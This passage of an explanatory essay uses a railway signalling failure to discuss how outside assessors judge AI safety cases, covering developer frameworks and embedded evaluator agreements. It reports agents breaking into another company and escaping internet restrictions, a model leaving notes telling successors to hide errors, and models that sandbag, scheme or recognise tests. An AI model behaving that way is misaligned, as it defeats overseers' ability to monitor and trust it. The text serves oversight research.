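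### How speed restrictions disappeared on the Cambrian line

Since 2011, trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales have run without lineside signals. At the Machynlleth control centre, a computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to move and its speed limits, which appear on a screen in the cab. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at a terminal, and a separate server passes them to the radio block centre.

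Late on 19 October 2017 the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. The restart wiped the temporary restrictions from its memory, and the server should have sent them again. It did not, probably because a corrupted database had stopped part of its program. Signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before letting trains run. The screen still showed every restriction in place, because the part of the program that had stopped should also have updated the screen.

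The next morning, three trains passed over the affected line and their drivers reported nothing. The fourth driver reported a fault after travelling at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction, set to give people at a level crossing enough warning of trains. There was no accident.

The design depended on the signallers' check. Signalling engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The speed limits needed level 4, but the server only met level 2. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, intended the check to make up the difference. This could only work if information reached the signallers' screen by a different route from the one that sent restrictions to the radio block centre.

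RAIB found that neither the system requirements nor the software requirements stated this explicitly. The software team in Spain, working from a specification written in France, probably didn't know about it. The supplier's hazard analysis required the screen to match the data in the radio block centre at all times, but the test assigned to this requirement, "test 27", contained nothing to show whether the system met it. The supplier also couldn't produce any documented analysis showing that it had recognised the danger of a single part of the program stopping.

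The server also had no generic product safety case. The Cambrian case relied instead on a version for a French high-speed line, and described that version as meeting its safety requirements without mentioning that its design was unfinished. The French project later moved temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, so that track staff would not have to check them. This happened to remove the weakness as well, but nobody made the same change in Wales.

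### What the independent assessor noticed

Lloyd's Register Rail assessed the safety case before a Network Rail panel approved it. The firm worked under Network Rail's own rules rather than the 2013 regulation, but Jovicic describes assessors under both as working in similar ways, so this example is a reasonable test of the model.

The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, noticed the gap and raised an observation in its most serious category, because it hadn't seen a report of a full independent assessment of the correct French version. Ansaldo replied that there was no product safety case, since the French client, SNCF, hadn't required one. It sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French signalling system. SNCF had raised five issues about the server in that review, all since closed. Lloyd's Register Rail took this as evidence of an independent assessment with no significant issues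 outstanding, and closed its observation.

Lloyd's Register Rail had asked a good question but accepted SNCF's review as the answer. The review showed that someone had looked at the French system, but not that anyone had examined whether one fault could defeat both the upload and the signallers' check. Lloyd's Register Rail could have asked for more analysis or left the observation open for the panel to see. RAIB says only that the panel might then have demanded more assurance. Network Rail hadn't asked the assessor to examine the server's requirements critically, and its own reviewers also missed the omission.

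The assessment was fairly verifiable, because the records were good enough for RAIB to retrace this exchange years later and identify where it went wrong. But the assessment seems to have been very insensitive to this hazard. A server with properly separated data routes could have come with the same French review, and the assessor would have had the same grounds for closing its observation.

After the incident, the supplier's engineers built a replica in a laboratory and stopped the suspect part of the program. The server appeared to keep working normally, as it had in Wales. A test like this before 2011 might well have exposed the weakness, but someone would first have had to think of stopping that part. That person could have got the idea from the theoretical failure analysis that RAIB says such software normally needs.

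The 2013 regulation might have helped, because it requires a proposer that relies on comparison with an existing system to show that the system has already proved safe in use under similar operating conditions. The French version wasn't yet in service when Lloyd's Register Rail closed its observation, and track staff rather than signallers managed its restrictions. The French version would apparently have failed both requirements if the assessor had enforced them.

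### What the investigators recommended

RAIB made five recommendations. Network Rail should adopt a mandatory safety procedure for buying and modifying critical software, covering the role of independent assessors and the reuse of previously accepted products. The supplier should review its safety processes, including how it spots missing independent data routes. Network Rail should also improve how it learns from software failures and make sure staff preserve the data when one happens. After this failure, staff restoring the service deleted the database and let the logs be overwritten, so RAIB could never confirm the original fault.

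The last recommendation was for a technical fix at safety integrity level 4 to replace the manual checks that staff had used since the incident. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from ORR to RAIB, lists this recommendation as closed in March 2024, more than six years after the restrictions disappeared.

RAIB also reminded assessors to be especially careful when a case relies on an earlier project that didn't follow the standard process, and to find out how broad and thorough another reviewer's work was before accepting its conclusions. This advice is hard to reconcile with the regulation's rule against questioning an accepted report, though an assessor can still ask whether the new conditions of use match the old ones.

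Ricardo, the successor to Lloyd's Register Rail, told RAIB that it had made its assessments more systematic. Its assessors now look for evidence that the supplier has implemented every safety requirement associated with a hazard. On the Cambrian project, that would have meant examining test 27 and checking what passing it would prove.

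## Settling the decision, the claim and the criteria

On the Cambrian line, the crucial omission fell under requirements that the assessor's instructions didn't cover. The same could easily happen to the assessor of an AI safety case, because no AI rule is as specific as the railway regulation about what a system definition or hazard record should contain. So before reading the case closely, the assessor should agree in writing which decision the case supports, what exactly it claims, the limits of that claim, and the criteria for judging it.

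### The decision and the people who can refuse it

Buhl and colleagues distinguish development from deployment. Development covers designing, training and fine-tuning a system and adding safeguards to it. Deployment means releasing the system to certain users or applying it to real tasks. Deployment can be internal, and a company may use a model for its own work long before any customer sees it.

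OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments called sandboxes, use by employees, and release. A model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains broader access, its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and the controls on the system around it matter more.

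A safety case written for one stage may therefore provide little evidence about safety at another. A model with detailed knowledge of pathogens might be safe to train in a good sandbox but unsafe to release. The choice of stage also affects whether the case comes early enough to prevent harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and a safety case due at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

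The assessor also needs to know who can refuse permission. For a British reactor, it is the regulator. At an AI company, it is usually a committee or a few executives, and the assessor should find out at the start whether any of them has to read the report.

### The exact claim

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, fixed the claims in advance. As described by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four:

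- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. A single log entry could refute the claim about internal use. The claim about detection concerns something that may never have happened, so an assessor would probably have to create an example, perhaps by training a model to subvert its instructions and checking whether the monitors detect it. The claim about strong evaluations needs a standard for "strong", because weak tests wouldn't bring out subversion either.

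Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how much precision a claim can require. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Footnotes specify the harm (comparable to COVID-19 or worse), the kind of team (one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes) and how scarce the experts are (for example, hundreds worldwide). They also set the baseline for comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that baseline, each new model could look harmless because last year's model was nearly as helpful.

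Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as crossed if, among other conditions, AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In its example, computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, which is a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

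When Anthropic published the threshold in February 2026, readers pointed out that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic published a correction in April (Anthropic, 2026). The two meanings are very different, since doubling research effort needn't double progress. An assessor who misread the threshold might have spent weeks surveying staff productivity instead of studying trends across several generations of models.

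A model can also cross a threshold without being dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What the claim covers, and for how long

Safety engineers draw a system boundary around everything the designer is responsible for. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) warns that if the boundary is too small, nobody will address some of the risks, and if it is too big, the designer will have to address risks it can't control.

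For an AI system, the boundary might include only the model, or also its tools, the software that monitors it and the staff who respond to alarms. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A boundary around the model alone would have excluded that gap. But OpenAI could hardly make promises about every internet service that an escaped agent might use.

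Engineers usually also limit a claim to specified operating conditions and to intended use, leaving out attacks. Neither limit fits a general-purpose model well, because people use it for tasks its developer never imagined, and when the harm is a biological weapon, the risk comes from attackers. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, so neither field's scope is enough on its own for an AI case that combines them.

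The assessor should therefore write down which attackers the claim covers. Anthropic's security standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but in May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders as well as state-compromised ones. After that change, the claim might no longer cover a skilled employee who steals a model for money, and someone who read only the headline claim would not know this.

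The same goes for the harms. Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault that has so far caused only small losses, such as a model pursuing a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard only when the losses reach billions, and who decides. An assessor can accept a narrow scope but should state in the opinion which harms it excludes.

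Safety cases for AI also go out of date quickly. METR's review, published on 5 November, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 between those dates. A case needs an end date and a list of events that would void it sooner, such as further training, new tools, a newly found security hole or the removal of a monitor.

For an invented company that wants its staff to use a new coding model, the agreed terms might look like this:

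| Item | Too loose to assess | Specific enough to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the model is safe | Whether 2,000 employees may use it for coding from 1 March |
| Who can refuse | Senior leadership | The chief scientist and the head of safety, each alone |
| Claim | Sabotage risk is low | The model can't put a flaw into training code that gets past review and monitoring |
| System | The model | This version, its coding tools, the monitor, human code reviewers and on-call staff |
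| Harm | Misalignment | Sabotage of later models, with theft by outsiders left to another assessment |
| Validity | Until further notice | Six months, or until the model gains internet access or the monitor changes |

### What developers now write

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant "critical capability level". It extends this review to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. The comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes the company as saying that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, and the examples it gives are all internal councils.

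Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind also published a worked safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They argue that a model that fails their tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly working against its developers). This gives an assessor a specific claim to challenge, but anyone applying it to a new model would still have to decide which deployment it covers and how soon to repeat the tests.

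Anthropic publishes risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases but cover many models at once. The first, in February 2026, assessed how far Anthropic's systems posed catastrophic risk in several categories, given their capabilities and the company's safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, so the scope of the argument is also open to assessment. An assessor can test that claim by listing the threats independently before reading Anthropic's list, as Dallas asks nuclear inspectors to do.

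In the reports, Anthropic also says whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. This question is broader than whether the model is safe enough. An assessor might agree that the risk is 1 in 1,000 but have no particular competence to judge whether the benefits justify it.

The consequences of a bad report are less clear. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone, because if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person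 who led the rewrite takes significant responsibility for it and accepts that Anthropic had let people think it was bound to pause.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewer.

OpenAI proposed starting earlier, while a model is still being trained. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on the framework.

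*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes how the process should work. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the case, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. If anyone later finds a problem that could void the case, such as a new security vulnerability, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect. Auditors should have enough access to check the contents.

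This is the most explicit answer so far to who can refuse and what ends a case's validity. However, insiders hold all three vetoes, and the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the earlier stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but it also said its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions, so the group could leave some decisions unreviewed.

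thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. One complaint is that they don't clearly count a model's failed or abandoned attempt at something harmful as an incident. For an assessor this matters a good deal, because a case could report no incidents when the model had tried repeatedly and the sandbox had held.

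### Judging by the developer's own framework

The easiest criterion to apply is compliance, which means whether the developer did what its own policy required. The policy is written down and most of the evidence is in the company's records, so a second assessor can easily retrace the verdict. That verdict supports a conclusion about whether the company keeps its commitments.

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy shows the weakness of a compliance check. The company completed one round of evaluations three days late because its staff were improving the elicitation. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. A compliance check would catch the delay, even though the extra time improved the tests, but would catch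 the weak elicitation only if the policy specified which techniques to use.

The developer can also change the criteria. An assessor checking Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 could have asked whether the company was obliged to pause. Under the new policy, from February 2026, the answer might be no for the same model and safeguards.

Companies may also have more than one framework to comply with. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European law, covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. A reader would learn very little about a training run from a clean opinion on compliance with that framework.

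### Judging against a stated limit

To judge whether a system is safe, an assessor needs a level of risk to compare it with, such as Buhl and colleagues' yearly limit of one in ten million for a mass-casualty event. By design, the verdict then depends on how dangerous the system is, because a more dangerous system comes closer to the limit or exceeds it.

The limit has to say what it applies to. If a company runs $n$ systems, each with an independent yearly chance $r$ of causing the event, the chance that at least one of them does is

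$$1-(1-r)^n \approx nr$$

when $nr$ is small. Twenty systems at one in ten million each give the company a risk of about two in a million, twenty times the limit that every one of them satisfies.

Nobody can establish figures this small by testing, just as railway engineers can't test a signalling system for 340,000 years. Developers have mostly avoided such figures. Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, and leaves both phrases to judgement. It admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Feakins and colleagues point out that if an outcome is as bad as human extinction, multiplying its probability by its severity gives an enormous number however small the probability, so the calculation alone can't determine when to stop adding safeguards. British regulators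 avoid this problem with the ALARP test.

A limit on capability is easier to measure than a limit on risk. The Greek trade outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds, and that developers would have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross one. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. An assessor could use a threshold like this to decide when a safety case is due, but would need other criteria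 to decide whether the case is good enough.

### Judging by good practice

The remaining option is comparison with relevant good practice, as in ONR's assessments. Frontier AI developers share some practices, but no body comparable to a nuclear regulator has judged most of them adequate. If every company tests with the same weak elicitation, even a company with a dangerous model will pass the comparison.

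The comparison may not be possible. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. An outside assessor with access to one company will usually know less about other laboratories' standards than that company does.

This gap is part of the argument in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins and colleagues. The argument starts from the reason AI researchers gave for borrowing safety cases, which is that dangerous industries use them successfully. That success supports AI safety cases only if AI developers adopt those industries' working methods as well as the name. The record of nuclear power or aviation doesn't support a document that a developer writes at release and calls a safety case.

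They find several of the methods missing or underdeveloped, including a systematic way of deciding which hazards count and a named owner for each residual risk, meaning the risk left after all the safeguards. For example, training a model on human ratings reduces harmful answers but can make the model more flattering, and someone has to explicitly accept that side effect or do more to reduce it. AI developers also lack a standard like ISO 26262, which carmakers can use to turn general duties into requirements for particular functions. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's capability levels look a little like the safety integrity levels used in signalling, but the companies set them under voluntary commitments, whereas integrity levels are usually based on an industry standard.

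Feakins and colleagues also address critics who would rather have developers collect evidence than write safety cases. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development, and that the criticism therefore applies only to thin safety cases.

Long, a doctoral student in the same York research community, is more doubtful that the methods will transfer. He argues that applying them to advanced AI raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work. Both positions seem partly right. Hazard logs, named risk owners and change control need no new science, and an assessor could ask for them today. It is harder to specify the conditions in which a model will behave safely, and a better-organised case could still rest on a guess about them. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses the York complaint because it requires an argument before training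 continues.

Good practice is easier to use for parts of the system that aren't specific to AI. Anthropic recommends that developers protect the most capable models at roughly "SL4", the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and an assessor can compare a company's defences with that level. For the AI-specific parts, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Its standards would at least be written down, and they would become good practice in ONR's sense once someone other than the companies had judged them adequate.

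### Who can act on an adverse finding

American law so far focuses mostly on whether developers comply with their own frameworks. GovAI notes that these voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. An assessor's finding that a company broke its own rules could therefore lead to a penalty, but the law doesn't require a favourable safety opinion before release.

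Two further Californian bills dealt directly with outside assessors. In its spring 2025 text, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models as safe, using standards the organisations set themselves. Developers that obtained a certificate would have had some protection in injury lawsuits. A developer that lost its certificate would have lost that protection but could have kept operating. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. It left other laws to determine what the auditors would give an opinion on. Bills change a good deal on their way through a legislature, so these versions are most useful as examples of how to design such a law.

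At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor's opinion on internal controls is closer to a judgement of compliance than of safety. Because the accord is voluntary, an adverse opinion doesn't stop anything unless the company acts on it.

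A federal statute could change that. A draft bill by Anthropic, which leaked in late 2026, was a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the draft would override significant parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous deployments, and would set what he considers an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. If he is right, an adverse safety finding could in principle lead the federal government to stop a release, but only in extreme cases, and states would lose some of their ability to act in other cases.

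State attorneys general have other routes. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) reports that they secured commitments about safety and security decisions when OpenAI restructured, and that the company's nonprofit parent is accountable for those decisions. An assessor's finding could be evidence that OpenAI had broken these commitments. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its guardrails. Some commentators doubt that the request can survive a free speech challenge.

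The quickest way to stop a model in late 2026 was for someone inside the company to refuse to release it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after finding in its own tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised.

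## Access, staff, time and independence

An exact claim is of little use to an assessor who can't access the evidence. To judge whether a coding model could slip a flaw past a company's reviewers, the assessor needs the model, the monitor's records, people who can explain them, computing power for tests, and permission to publish the result. The developer controls all of these. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting assessors work inside the company, on quite different terms.

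### What each kind of access is for

Until recently, outside testers usually got the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. And a finished model may recognise when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result.

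Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, help an assessor find when a behaviour began. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from the user. Someone who tested only the released model might see no such notes, and couldn't tell whether OpenAI had trained the habit away or the model had become better at hiding it.

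For an inability argument, the assessor also needs a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to. Fine-tuning can reveal more of the model's abilities, including any it is deliberately holding back (sandbagging).

Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, help explain a result. Two models that fail the same hacking exercise get the same score, but their traces might show that one misread an error message while the other suspected it was being tested and failed on purpose. A trace isn't a complete record of what happened inside the model, but without it the assessor has to guess why the model failed.

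The most useful documents are internal records that were not written for publication. To assess a training run, Apollo Research would look at the simulated environments in which the model trained, the rewards it received, transcripts of its attempts, the datasets, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Raw test logs matter because they can show tool failures that the summary in the safety case may leave out. If the model's tools crashed in a third of the attempts, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Incident reports can reveal attempts that failed only because a sandbox contained them.

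Staff can tell the assessor what the documents leave out. On the Cambrian line, an assessor might have found the unwritten requirement in an afternoon by asking the programmers what the signallers' screen was for.

Computing power determines how hard the assessor can push the model, since AISI found that raising the cap on it changes what agents can do. An outside test with a small computing budget may do harm if the developer then cites the low score as independent confirmation. Finally, the assessor needs the right to publish. A finding that only the developer can read may still lead to a fix, but other assessors can't check it, and regulators and customers can't act on it.

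### What each level of access lets an assessor conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about the properties of a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines more of the company. AAL-1 was the best existing practice when they published the scheme in January 2026, and they recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

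AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the organisation. They don't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important.

A company might claim that no model has tried to disable a monitor during internal use. An assessor with little access could conclude only that the incident list the company supplied contains no such attempt. An assessor who had searched the monitoring system and questioned the people who run it could say that the search found none, and describe what it covered. To say that nobody had hidden an attempt, an assessor would need a way to detect deleted or altered records. All three would report finding no attempts, so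 a reader who doesn't know how much access the assessor had could easily mistake the first conclusion for the third.

The levels mainly indicate how far the company could have misled the assessor, and they don't guarantee good tests. An assessor with full access could still elicit a model badly, and the resulting opinion would be well informed but have little hazard sensitivity.

Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the assessors OpenAI has since chosen. They know the practical obstacles well, but deeper access would also benefit their employers.

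### Anthropic's terms

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to admit such assessors, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The negotiations that followed were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets.

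Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

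Anthropic does not give assessors access to customer data, legally privileged material or its models' architecture. It excludes architecture because assessors may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. This exclusion could matter because a model's architecture affects how much thinking it can do without writing anything down, and whether its reasoning trace is trustworthy may depend partly on that.

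Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. The six also work separately from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for assessors, and METR is in the highest. In the middle tier, assessors receive more information than in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. In the lowest, they carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. After a pilot review of the previous one, it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving SecureBio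 broader rights. Until it has those rights, readers can't infer much from a lack of published criticism by SecureBio.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks that models behave as intended. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had named Accenture its first embedded evaluator. By mid-October that work was still at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's.

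### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI began with principles, published in September, that listed four areas for outside assessment, the first being its safety cases (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It wanted assessors to check whether the evidence was sound and whether teams had followed the conditions of a safety case, and it expected several assessors to divide the work by expertise. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

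OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations include Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and questions |
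| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no publication of results about models used only internally |
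| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |

Apollo's access is the best documented. It includes relevant code and training data, records of reinforcement learning runs with rewards and any available reasoning traces, and the ability to query checkpoints. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable.

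Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. In passages that thezvi reproduces, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then tell readers how the redaction affects its conclusions and their ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the pilot. They are valuable because readers who know that a conclusion rests on hidden evidence can give it less weight, even though they still can't check it.

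Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer's offhand remark can be wrong and a formal statement makes the company answerable for it. British nuclear inspectors are also wary of assurances given in meetings, but those assurances usually help the operator, and the inspector decides whether to accept them. Here the company decides whether to confirm statements that may count against it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can look for a gap in the logs. If those logs fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo may only be able to tell readers that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something.

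Apollo can speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it may suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that employees are the ones who help an assessor find blind spots. She also points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

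OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to meet people who aren't yet on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being assessed. That may be true for a particular claim, but it isn't the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step and thinks the assessors are good choices. He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. The September principles included a version of that question.

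### Testing the developer's own claims

Apollo described the design behind its pilot in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026), about six weeks before the agreement. The paper concerns a model's tendency to subvert its developers, that is, to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims about this tendency with confidence before continuing to build frontier AI. The developer makes the claims, and the embedded evaluator tries to verify or falsify them.

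To test the claim that training didn't reward subversion, the assessor might sample the environments in which the model trained and look for any where it earned a higher reward by, for example, switching off a check. The assessor would then give checkpoints from before and after that stage of training a similar opportunity in a new setting. If the later checkpoint takes the opportunity more often, that casts doubt on the claim, and the report can identify the environment, the rewards and the two checkpoints.

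Assessing a safety case by argument review and testing is close to a hybrid of an audit and a test. As in an audit, the parties agree on the claims beforehand, and the record connects each conclusion to its evidence. As in a test, the evidence comes from the model and its training, so a model that behaves worse should receive a worse finding. The assessor also knows from the start which claim each experiment bears on, which avoids the problem of a skilled tester discovering something alarming that doesn't clearly refute any claim.

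The assessment then depends on the wording of the claims, which changed between October and November. In Apollo's October design, the developer claims that strong evaluations suggest the model has no propensity for subversion. In the pilot, the claim is that strong evaluations don't elicit subversion. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could satisfy the pilot's version while violating the original. The October text also requires that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas in the pilot it need only be detectable. Legible reasoning in a log can still go undetected if no monitor reads the log. The pilot's versions are easier to investigate in four months, but Apollo's reports should make clear that they are weaker.

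The claims also cover only one kind of danger. A model that loyally helps a user design a pathogen could satisfy all four. If an assessor only tests the developer's claims, someone else needs to ask whether they are the right claims. METR was free to choose its own searches at OpenAI, which partly fills this gap, but only for one training run.

### Six people in a very large archive

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the Anthropic team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping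 up with the reading that employee-level access brings, and calls the usual result "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

Some invented numbers give a sense of the problem. If six people each work for 80 days and read 50 transcripts a day, they read 24,000. If they chose the transcripts at random and found no attempt at subversion, the highest rate $p$ consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

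$$(1-p)^{24{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{24{,}000} = \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

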